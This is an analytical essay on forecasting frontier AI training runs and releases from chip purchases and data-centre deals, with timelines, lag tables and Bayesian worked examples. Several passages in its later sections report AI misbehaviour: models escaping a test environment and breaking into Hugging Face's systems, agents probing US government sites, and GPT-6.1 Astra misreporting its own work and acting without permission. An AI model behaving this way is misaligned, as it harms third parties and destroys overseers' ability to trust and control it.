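In mid-2024, the developer Crusoe agreed to build a 200-megawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, as the first phase of a campus that could eventually draw 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle leased the buildings to provide computing to OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, its programme to secure ten gigawatts of American capacity by 2029, with Abilene as the first site. By March, Crusoe had committed to the full 1.2 gigawatts. A forecaster looking up the site's size could therefore have found either 200 megawatts or 1.2 gigawatts, depending on the date of the article.

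Oracle delivered the first racks of NVIDIA's GB200 systems in June 2025. In a July 22 statement quoted by Thompson, OpenAI said it had recently started "early training and inference workloads" on them. Few racks were in place only a month after the first delivery, so this was probably not the start of a frontier run.

GPT-5.5 was the first flagship model known to have been trained at the site. OpenAI released it on April 23, 2026, and six days later confirmed in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained the model there. Astra followed on September 3. OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Research vice-president Aidan Clark told reporters that these chips were for pretraining, the Chinese business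 outlet Yicai reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had never used that many GPUs in one run.

Some coverage inflated the number. PC Gamer took a post by Jensen Huang to mean 100,000 server racks. Each rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so that would be 7.2 million GPUs, or 18 times the 400,000 that Huang said would come online for later models.

#### The chief executive's remark

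Sam Altman gave outsiders an unusually direct clue about training at Abilene, but it was hard to interpret. He said on stage in Washington that OpenAI was "training right now" at the site and that he thought the model would be the best in the world, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. A photo caption in Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026) dates the appearance to March 11, 2026.

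Altman did not name the model. Thompson thought it was likely GPT-6, but GPT-5.5 fits the remark at least as well, because Thompson's own timeline has it finishing training that same month and Brockman described it in early April as a new pretrained model. The release was six weeks away if Altman meant GPT-5.5 and almost six months away if he meant Astra. A chief executive's public statement that a large run was under way at a named site is about the best evidence an outsider can hope for, but it left the release date uncertain by more than four months.

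Thompson estimates that OpenAI began training Astra around January 2026 and finished pretraining around July. Both dates are guesses, and pretraining may have ended earlier. OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal version of Astra on August 1, and Altman was demonstrating the model to officials in Washington that week, so some post-training must have happened before then.

#### What else affected the date

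Several events unrelated to chip deliveries changed the schedule. Altman told the Washington audience that extreme weather had temporarily shut down the Abilene site. Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI also spent extra time on safeguards because Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks". Without the incident, Astra might well have come out in August.

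OpenAI also freed compute by cancelling Sora, its video generator. In an April 2 interview, Altman said the company needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of models, and Brockman later gave Stratechery a similar reason. A cancellation like this may be a better sign of a coming training run than a new hardware order, because the freed chips are already installed and working. It is far from conclusive, though, since a lab short of compute could just as easily use the chips to serve customers.

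### Whether better models still need giant clusters

Lockwood argued in May 2026, based on GPT-4.5's short life, that developers no longer need giant clusters to build better models. If he is right, a large purchase is weaker evidence of a large run than it was a few years ago, because labs may be receiving machines they ordered for a strategy they have since dropped.

The dates and description Lockwood gives for the model match GPT-4.5, though he doesn't name it. In his account, Microsoft spent a great deal on the machine, OpenAI used its full capacity, and the resulting model "wasn't very good".

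GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) for it as for GPT-4o, its mainstream model at the time. Lockwood assumed that OpenAI's profit margin was no higher on GPT-4.5, in which case the larger model would have needed about 15 times as many GPUs. If GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 120 H100s. Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Lockwood thinks the company trained on a smaller, older machine, had been much better received.

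Microsoft and Amazon nevertheless unveiled even larger training clusters in the autumn of 2025. Lockwood attributed this mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft's Fairwater project dates from 2023, when GPT-4 had just made greater scale look like the obvious way to improve models. He thought labs had found better ways by the time such sites opened, and he doubted that anyone could justify another generation of giant clusters.

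His cost estimate is rough. OpenAI may have set a high price because it was short of chips and wanted to discourage heavy use. A model spread across 120 GPUs can also answer many people at once, so the number of GPUs does not determine the cost of an answer. More importantly, he was generalising from one disappointing model. GPT-4.5 might have failed because very large models had stopped being worthwhile, or because it was badly timed or designed.

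#### The evidence from Astra

Four months later, Astra provided a fairly direct test. OpenAI had put more chips than ever into pretraining a single model at a single site, which is what Lockwood thought had stopped paying off. These are some of the results from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, with those of its previous flagship:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 (learning unfamiliar environments) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
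| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra was clearly more successful than GPT-4.5. Its gains on the first three tests were large, and OpenAI could sell it at a price people would pay, $50 per million output tokens at launch, a third of GPT-4.5's $150. A giant run can evidently still produce a useful model that is affordable to operate.

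The giant cluster's share of the improvement is much harder to determine. OpenAI credited its work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining, and it ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings changed. On the last three tests, Astra barely beat a model OpenAI had trained on 100,000 chips or fewer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of Astra, and outsiders don't know what hardware Anthropic used to train it. So Lockwood may still be right that a lab can get better models without a record run.

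Astra fits less well with his observation that developers now prefer runs of hours or days. OpenAI has not published the length of the run, but its claim that the run was its largest implies a rough minimum length. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 is 70,000 H100s for about 128 days. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast, would need about 36 days to do the same computation. The low and high ends of the ranges give 14 and 66 days.

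The run could have been shorter if OpenAI meant the number of chips by "largest", or if OpenAI used faster, lower-precision arithmetic. But Altman also told his Washington audience that training a model takes a gigantic number of GPUs "weeks or months". The largest runs therefore probably take weeks, even if short ones are common.

His point about sunk costs is still useful, because a company that orders a giant cluster for one purpose may change its mind in the two or three years before the building is finished. This makes it less certain that any particular site will host a record run, especially when the order is old. Plans don't always change, though. OpenAI and its partners committed to Abilene before GPT-4.5 came out and still used it afterwards for a record run, Astra.

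### The lags compared

The table gives the known dates for each model, with the number of days until release in brackets. It includes GPT-5.5 because that model shares a site with Astra. "By" means the event may have happened earlier, so the lag is a minimum.

| Model | Deal, plan or machine announced | First chips delivered | Cluster working | Training begun | Model released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
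| GPT-3 | July 22, 2019 (325) | Unknown | By May 19, 2020 (23) | Unknown | June 11, 2020 |
| Llama 3 | January 18, 2024 (91) | Unknown | By January 18, 2024 (91) | By January 18, 2024 (91) | April 18, 2024 |
| Grok 3 | June 5, 2024 (257) | About July 3, 2024 (229) | September 2, 2024 (168) | July 22, 2024, perhaps in part (210) | February 17, 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | May 21, 2024 (282) | Unknown | By May 21, 2024 (282) | Probably by May 28, 2024 (275) | February 27, 2025 |
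| GPT-5.5 | January 21, 2025 (457) | June 2025 (about 310) | Partly, by July 22, 2025 (275) | By March 11, 2026, if Altman meant this model (43) | April 23, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | January 21, 2025 (590) | June 2025 (about 445) | Partly, by July 22, 2025 (408) | By March 11, 2026, if Altman meant this model (176) | September 3, 2026 |

The lag from announcement to release ranges from 91 to 590 days. Some of this variation comes from the choice of starting point. Counting from Crusoe's agreement in mid-2024 instead of the Stargate announcement would add about six months to both Abilene rows. For GPT-4.5, the machine was already finished when it was announced, so the lag from the order must have been much longer than 282 days.

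On these figures, the lag from a working cluster to launch is no steadier than the lag from announcement, though it should be, because it leaves out construction and delivery. Grok 3 came out 168 days after its cluster was online, GPT-4.5 at least 282 days after, and Astra 408 days after the first workloads at Abilene. The longest of these lags is about 2.4 times the shortest, compared with 2.3 times for the same three models' lags from announcement.

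The spread in the lags comes mostly from the date used for Abilene. Only part of the site was running in July 2025, and OpenAI has not said when it had 100,000 GPUs ready to work together. If that happened around January 2026, when Thompson thinks training began, the lag for Astra falls to about eight months, and all three lags lie between roughly five and a half months and a little over nine. The lag from a working cluster probably is steadier, but a forecaster would need to know when the whole cluster was ready, and companies rarely disclose that.

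Public statements about training were more useful than hardware announcements. Before four of these releases, Zuckerberg (January 2024), OpenAI (May 2024), Musk (July 2024) and Altman (March 2026) said that a run was under way. Each release followed within about nine months, whichever model Altman meant. By comparison, the first flagship model from Abilene came 15 months after the Stargate announcement. Four cases are not many, though, and executives may prefer to talk about runs that are going well.

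### Announcements made after training has started

Whether a run began within six months of an announcement depended largely on how much of the machine already existed. xAI's plan became public during construction, and training began one and a half to three months later. When Microsoft presented its finished machine in May 2024, OpenAI had just started its next frontier run or was about to. But six months after the Stargate announcement, OpenAI had only just begun using the first racks at Abilene.

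In other cases the training had already started, so the hardware news could not have predicted it. Microsoft revealed its 2020 machine after OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Zuckerberg announced his target while Meta was training Llama 3. OpenAI confirmed the hardware behind GPT-5.5 only after releasing the model. When it launched Astra, it told reporters how many GPUs it had used for that model.

Companies have good reasons to wait before announcing hardware. A finished machine is safer to advertise than a plan that may run late, and describing hardware early reveals a lab's plans to competitors. News about hardware therefore tends to appear close to a launch, whether or not it gave anyone a useful warning.

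The largest developers also sign deals so often that almost any launch will come shortly after one. In late April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had added more than three gigawatts of capacity in the previous 90 days, during which it also released GPT-5.5. In August it signed the Ohio deal with NVIDIA, and Astra came out in September. At that point the Ohio site was still years from opening, and the agreement to build at Abilene was already two years old.

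## Purchases without a launch, and launches without a purchase

Several well-known large clusters since 2023 have not led to a released model, or have not yet. A forecaster who studied only released models would miss these cases and conclude that big clusters always lead to a release. In most of them, the company still carried out a large training run and the plan failed afterwards, so they are better evidence against expecting a release than against expecting a run.

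### Inflection's 22,000 chips

On June 29, 2023, Inflection AI (2023), the startup behind the chatbot Pi, announced that it had raised $1.3 billion and was building the world's largest AI cluster, with 22,000 H100s. NVIDIA was an investor and the chip supplier, as it later was for SSI. Inflection AI described the rollout as "actively under way" and planned to use the cluster for training and deployment. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* reported an existing setup of 3,584 H100s, about a sixth of the target.

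On November 22, 2023, Inflection said it had finished training Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s, using about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is around half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so on a generous reading it was a frontier training run. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have taken 58 days, which suggests it started in late September. It would therefore have been correct to read the June announcement as a sign of an imminent run.

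The full cluster could have done much more. Inflection gave its speed as 22 exaFLOPS, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the estimate for GPT-4. In November Inflection said it looked forward to training larger models on all 22,000 chips. But its next model, Inflection-2.5, came out on March 7, 2024, and the company said it had needed only 40% of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training run for Inflection-2.5 was no larger than the one for Inflection-2.

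Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff soon followed. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, and no public model trained on the whole cluster ever appeared.

A forecaster could have found little warning of this in the June announcement. Inflection had money, a product, a supplier's backing and some working chips. Like SSI and Thinking Machines, it was also a young company whose plans depended on a few people. A large established lab can lose a founder and still carry out the training run it bought its chips for.

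### Behemoth and Grok 5

Meta introduced Llama 4 Behemoth on April 5, 2025, while the model was still in training, and released two smaller models the same day. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the roughly 30 trillion tokens in Meta's training data. Meta reported using 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each. At that speed, the computation would take about 48 days.

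Zuckerberg had described a Meta cluster of over 100,000 H100s the previous October, so Behemoth used less than a third of it. Behemoth's training compute was also about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which had come out in February. Meta's purchases had made a frontier run possible, but the biggest model it presented was well behind the frontier in compute.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had aimed to launch Behemoth in April, then June, and had now postponed it to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Meta had not released it by the end of the year. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4.5 for a few months, but Behemoth reached the public only indirectly, through Maverick, a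 smaller model that Meta had trained partly on Behemoth's outputs.

Grok 5 is also late, although SpaceXAI can train it on Colossus 2, the largest known AI site. Musk has given these dates for the model:

| Date of statement | When Musk expected Grok 5 |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Before the end of 2025 |
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| November 10, 2026 | Perhaps two or three months later, so January or February 2027 |

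The last two dates come from 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese account of the project. It confirms that Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026, more than eight months after the end of the first quarter. Grok 3 had missed its date by only about seven weeks.

The purchase led to training. Musk said on April 8, 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. He had said the previous November that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, but in April he did not say which of the two models would be Grok 5. Parameter counts alone don't determine training compute, since a model may use only a small part of its parameters for each token, as Behemoth did. Still, a developer would be unlikely to train a model of either size with little compute.

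Meanwhile, the company kept working on smaller models. Grok 4.5's 1.5-trillion-parameter base finished training by May, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). In mid-July Musk expected the 2-trillion-parameter Grok 4.6 to finish its initial training within a week. Versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing by the end of the year. Asked in November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said no, though he thought Grok 5 should.

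A software rewrite may also have held Grok 5 back. Musk said in December that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's software for training, reinforcement learning and inference. The work must have started by about June, shortly after he described the seven models. Rewriting software while a set of large runs depends on it could easily delay them, although Musk expects new models to benefit from the changes.

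SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the developer Reflection, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. 新智元, citing a SpaceX securities filing, reports an agreement to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Some of those may be at Colossus 1, which Anthropic also rents. If all of them were Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, each worth about two and a half H100s, they would make up 55% of the site's 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. A forecaster who knew the size of Colossus 2 but not its tenants could have overestimated the hardware available for Grok 5 by a factor of two.

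### Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have ordered large numbers of NVIDIA chips since 2023, partly to develop their own AI industries and partly to rent out computing power. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s through KAUST, a research university, and that the UAE had secured thousands of NVIDIA chips.

A few weeks later, in September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, the best-known Gulf model of that period and then one of the largest models anyone could download. But the institute had trained it on up to 4,096 older A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, not on the chips whose purchase had been in the news. Training the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4.

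Later orders were much bigger. In May 2025 Humain, a new company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it would buy several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips over five years, starting with 18,000. That month G42, an Abu Dhabi company, agreed to build a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. US export rules then became the main obstacle. The US government did not authorise sales to Humain and G42, of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, until November 2025, six months after Humain's announcement. Anyone who had read that announcement as a sign of an imminent run would have expected the run to start by about the time the chips could legally leave the US.

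Under the earlier assumptions for Blackwell chips, 35,000 of them could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than half the compute used to train Grok 3. That would have been enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but neither country's developers released anything close to the frontier through 2025. Humain's main language model, ALLaM, had 34 billion parameters and specialised in Arabic. The company also planned to host American customers, including xAI. If one of those customers trains a frontier model in Saudi Arabia, the chips will have led to a launch by a company that didn't buy them.

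A government or state-owned buyer may also place a very large chip order with no plan to train a frontier model. It may want diplomatic ties with Washington, for example, or a source of income other than oil.

### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in a November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning,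 pretraining and inference to safety-related projects, while its current models stayed available.

On this account, hardware did not delay the run. Earlier in November, Anthropic had disclosed hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments, but a forecaster could not have predicted from them that the company would decide to wait.

How much a six-week delay matters depends on the date of the forecast. A forecast made on November 2, the day of that disclosure, that a run would start within six months had until May 2, 2027 to come true, and both the old and new start dates fall well before then. A six-month forecast based on Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, agreed by May 20, 2026, would have expired on November 20. If Anthropic started no other frontier run in the meantime, that forecast might just have come true on the original schedule, but it failed on the new one.

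If a run is certain to start within six months and every day is equally likely, a six-week delay pushes about 23% of the possible start dates past the deadline. Voluntary delays of this length should therefore lower the forecast probability, but by much less than an unfinished building would.

The announcement also revealed when a frontier lab had intended to begin pretraining, which outsiders would normally never learn. It came at the end of the month in which pretraining was supposed to start.

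### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI interrupted training twice in the second half of 2026. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, covers the new safeguards.

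GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days later. It was already nearly finished when the report appeared, so news that a lab has stopped training may be very weak evidence about its next release. Stopping is more likely to affect the model after that.

The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. The company gave no date for resuming. A forecaster relying on the August deal for data centres in Ohio, then only weeks old, would have had no reason to expect the pause.

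Within days OpenAI also decided not to release a model it had already trained. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on September 28 that GPT-6.1 Astra had been days or weeks from an October launch. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

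Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, saw OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses as parts of the same effort to slow down, but they are quite different for a forecaster. Anthropic's postponed run had used none of its planned compute by the end of November, and the company still expected to carry it out. OpenAI had already used the compute to train Astra, and it said it would work on the safety of later models instead of trying to release this one. Someone who predicted that OpenAI would train the model and release it to the public in October would have been right about the training but wrong about the release.

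GPT-6.1 Astra may not have involved a new frontier run. It was due about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and its version number suggests an improved edition of the same model, which OpenAI could have made mostly through further post-training. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that new Sol and Luna models had also followed Astra within the same month. Models released weeks apart are unlikely to each need their own record-size pretraining run, let alone their own hardware purchase.

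### Models that needed no new purchase

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Microsoft had announced its new training cluster less than four months earlier, so an outsider could easily have concluded that o1 was trained on it.

Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained o1 on a smaller, older cluster. He points out that o1 and GPT-4.5 came out close enough together that they probably used different machines, and that Microsoft never mentioned building a second giant cluster. OpenAI also published a video about how hard GPT-4.5 had been to train, but no such video about o1.

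The timing is the strongest of these arguments. GPT-4.5 probably kept the new cluster busy that summer while OpenAI was preparing o1, and the company had plenty of other chips. The missing announcement and video are much weaker evidence, because companies leave many machines unannounced and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep quiet about a new method. Lockwood's work at Microsoft makes his guess better informed than most, but he presents it as an inference.

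A lab can build a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a model it already has. This took relatively little compute at first, but it may no longer let a lab avoid large purchases, since later models that use a new method may need far more hardware than the first. According to IT之家, xAI used the roughly 200,000 GPUs of Colossus for reinforcement learning as well as other training for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

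The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many more people when it released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. A week later, NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether good models still required so many chips.

According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. The chips probably drew around 2.5 megawatts. At $30,000 each, they would have cost about $60 million, and a purchase of that size rarely makes the news.

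The US restricted exports of the H800 in October 2023, so DeepSeek must have acquired its H800s at least 14 months before V3 appeared, unless it later bought them from someone else's stock. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s by 2021, several years before V3. The hardware came first here too, but long before the model, and no announcement drew attention to it.

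Training DeepSeek's V3 was not a frontier run in the sense used here. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta had released five months earlier. V3 therefore shows that a lab can release a model near the frontier in quality without doing a record run, but not that a lab can do a record run without a large purchase. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, which probably used more chips than the final run.

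Launches without a visible purchase, such as o1 and DeepSeek, matter as much as purchases without a launch when predicting launches. If good models often appear this way, a forecaster who waits for a purchase will miss some of them. These cases matter much less for predicting frontier training runs.

### Runs that nobody hears about

Whether a case counts as a failure depends on the event the forecaster had in mind:

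| Case | Large run known? | Model released by early December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | Yes, on 5,000 chips, but none on all 22,000 | Only from smaller runs |
| Behemoth | Yes | No known release |
| Colossus 2 and Grok 5 | Yes | No |
| Humain | No | Only smaller models |
| Anthropic's next model | Postponed | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Trained, perhaps without new pretraining | No |

In nearly all of these cases, no model followed the purchase. But only Humain and Anthropic are clear cases with no known large training run, and Anthropic may need only a few more weeks. A dataset that recorded only releases would therefore make hardware purchases look like a much poorer sign of training than they were.

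These failures are also unusual because outsiders found out about them. Meta presented Behemoth before it was ready, and Musk often talks about unfinished models. GPT-6.1 Astra was so close to launch that its cancellation made the news. If OpenAI had dropped it two months earlier, probably nobody outside the company and its partners would have known it existed.

When a lab buys chips and then says nothing, it may never have started a training run, may have abandoned one because training went wrong, or may have finished a model and kept it for its own researchers. The public record is the same in each case. OpenAI's spending on unreleased models in 2024 suggests that some labs train models during these silences, but Epoch AI's estimate combines that spending with experiments and other research, so it doesn't show how many large runs there were.

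Release names also make it harder to count training runs. If SpaceXAI's 6-trillion-parameter model disappoints and the company releases the 10-trillion one as Grok 5, the public record will show one delayed model, even though there were two runs and one failed. A lab can also continue training an abandoned model with different data and release it under another name.

Suppose a researcher collects 20 large hardware purchases by AI labs and finds public evidence that a frontier run followed eight of them within six months. If no run followed the other 12, the share of purchases followed by a run is 40%. If secret runs followed four of the 12, it is 60%, and if secret runs followed all of them, it is 100%. Collecting more purchases would not narrow this range unless the researcher also learned what happened in the cases without public evidence.

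Silence after a purchase is still some evidence that no run began, and it is stronger evidence when the lab usually discloses its work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab started a run soon after its purchase, and a 60% chance that outsiders would hear of such a run within a year. After a year of silence, the chance that the lab started one falls to 29%. If outsiders had only a 20% chance of hearing about it, the figure would be 44%. SSI, which publishes almost nothing, is probably closer to the second case.

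Even a public statement can leave doubt about what a lab is doing. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. An employee does seem likely to expose an outright lie, but less likely to expose a normal gap between runs that the company presented in a flattering way. The chips would be busy in both cases, so no one could tell them apart from satellite images or power bills.

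People inside the company could tell whether pretraining was due in November and whether it began in January. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who could confirm both if they are allowed to publish what they see. For labs without such arrangements, the best new source may be securities filings, like the one in which SpaceX disclosed how many GPUs it supplies to Anthropic. These filings identify the tenant and the number of chips, but they usually wouldn't show that a run had been abandoned, because the tenant would keep paying rent.

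## How far a purchase should change a forecast

A chip deal can only change an existing forecast, so a forecaster has to start with the base rate, which is how often similar labs start a frontier run in a given six-month period. The likelihood ratio then determines how far the deal should move the forecast.

The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule:

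new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% forecast that a run is near is the same as odds of 1 to 4. If labs are four times as likely to sign a deal when a run is near as when one is not, a deal raises those odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. If they are equally likely to sign either way, the ratio is one and the forecast stays at 20%, however large the deal. The ratios in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has a complete enough record of deals and training runs to measure them.

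### A lab that releases models often

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between late April and early September 2026, an average of about nine and a half weeks apart. If a lab releases a major model every ten weeks on average, at random intervals, the chance of at least one release in the next 26 weeks is 1 − e^(−2.6), or 92.6%, before considering any news about chips.

A lab like this also signs deals frequently. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To triple again in 2026, OpenAI would have to add 3.8 gigawatts, or more than 300 megawatts a month. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster, about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies growing this quickly need new hardware regardless of their training schedule.

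Suppose the lab signs a large deal in 55% of months when a release is less than six months away, and in 50% of other months. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and a deal raises the forecast of a release within six months from 92.6% to 93.2%. Even a ratio of five would raise it only to 98.4%, because a release was already very likely.

The start of a frontier run is less certain. For a lab that starts one a year, the same ratio of 1.1 raises the forecast chance of a start within six months from 50% to 52%.

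A launch is also poor evidence of a new pretraining run. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of comments about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, Nesov compared the prices and training data cutoff dates of OpenAI's models. He concluded that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 probably all came from one pretrained model, and that OpenAI trained a new, bigger one for GPT-5.5. Someone who saw a hardware deal in that period and predicted a launch would probably have been right, but the launch would not have been evidence of new pretraining.

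### A lab that has released nothing

If one in ten young labs with plenty of money and no released model starts a frontier run in a given year, the base rate for such a lab is about 5% for six months and 20% for two years. If such a lab signs a large chip deal in 20% of months when a run is coming and in 5% of other months, the likelihood ratio is four.

If the chips can arrive within a few weeks, the deal raises the six-month forecast from 5% to 17%. If the first delivery is about ten months away, as it was for Thinking Machines, the chips come too late to affect the six-month forecast, which should stay near 5%. With a ratio of four, the two-year forecast still rises from 20% to 50%, because most of that period comes after delivery.

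A release within six months is even less likely. Suppose its base rate is 3%. A lab about to release a model would already have trained it, and would not especially need chips that arrive afterwards. The deal could even lower the forecast if the lab explained, as SSI did, that its research had only now become worth scaling. FutureSearch's forecasts for SSI were similarly very low for 2026 and much higher for the period to 2029.

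### From a letter of intent to a working cluster

The same purchase becomes better evidence as the hardware gets closer to use. The table shows how the young lab's six-month forecasts might change, assuming the purchase is large enough for a frontier run.

| Latest evidence | Likelihood ratio for a run | Chance that a run starts | Likelihood ratio for a release | Chance of a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
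| None | – | 5% | – | 3% |
| Letter of intent | 1.2 | 6% | 1 | 3% |
| Firm order, with delivery in a few weeks | 4 | 17% | 1 | 3% |
| Most of the chips delivered | 10 | 34% | 1.5 | 4% |
| Working cluster | 30 | 61% | 5 | 13% |

Even with a working cluster, there is a 39% chance of no frontier run, because the lab might use the cluster for experiments or rent it out. A release within six months remains unlikely because the lab would have to train, post-train and test the model in that time. xAI barely managed this with Grok 3.

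Each ratio in the table applies to the forecast made before any news of the purchase, so it already includes the earlier stages. A forecaster who moved to 17% after the firm order should multiply the odds by 2.5 on delivery, which is the delivery ratio of 10 divided by the firm-order ratio of 4. Multiplying all four ratios together would count the same purchase four times and give a 99% chance of a run.

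News of a delivery can also mislead. Nesov points out that a meaningful part of a new generation of hardware is usually online several months to a year before the bulk of it, and that the first news of cloud access appears when that early part comes online. A report that a lab has received its first racks should therefore count for less than the table's 34%.

Forecasting the size of a run is partly arithmetic, because the number of chips limits how much compute the run can use. If SSI has 0.25 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems in 2028, as FutureSearch's forecast implies, it will have nearly 90,000 GPUs. Using all of them for 90 days, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Vera Rubin, would give about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. SSI could train for longer or use only some of the chips, and the purchase alone is not enough to predict which.

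### The deals people remember

People who expect a launch after every chip deal can usually name several examples, most of them real, but they have probably forgotten many deals that led to nothing. Suppose labs sign 100 large deals, and launches follow 30 of them within six months. An observer who remembers 90% of the deals with a launch and 20% of the others will recall 27 with a launch and 14 without. Launches will then seem to follow 66% of deals, when the true figure is 30%.

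Launches make this bias worse because they bring old hardware back into the news, as Astra's launch did. Companies have no similar occasion to discuss clusters that never produced a model, so most of the well-documented cases, such as Colossus and Grok 3, are successes.

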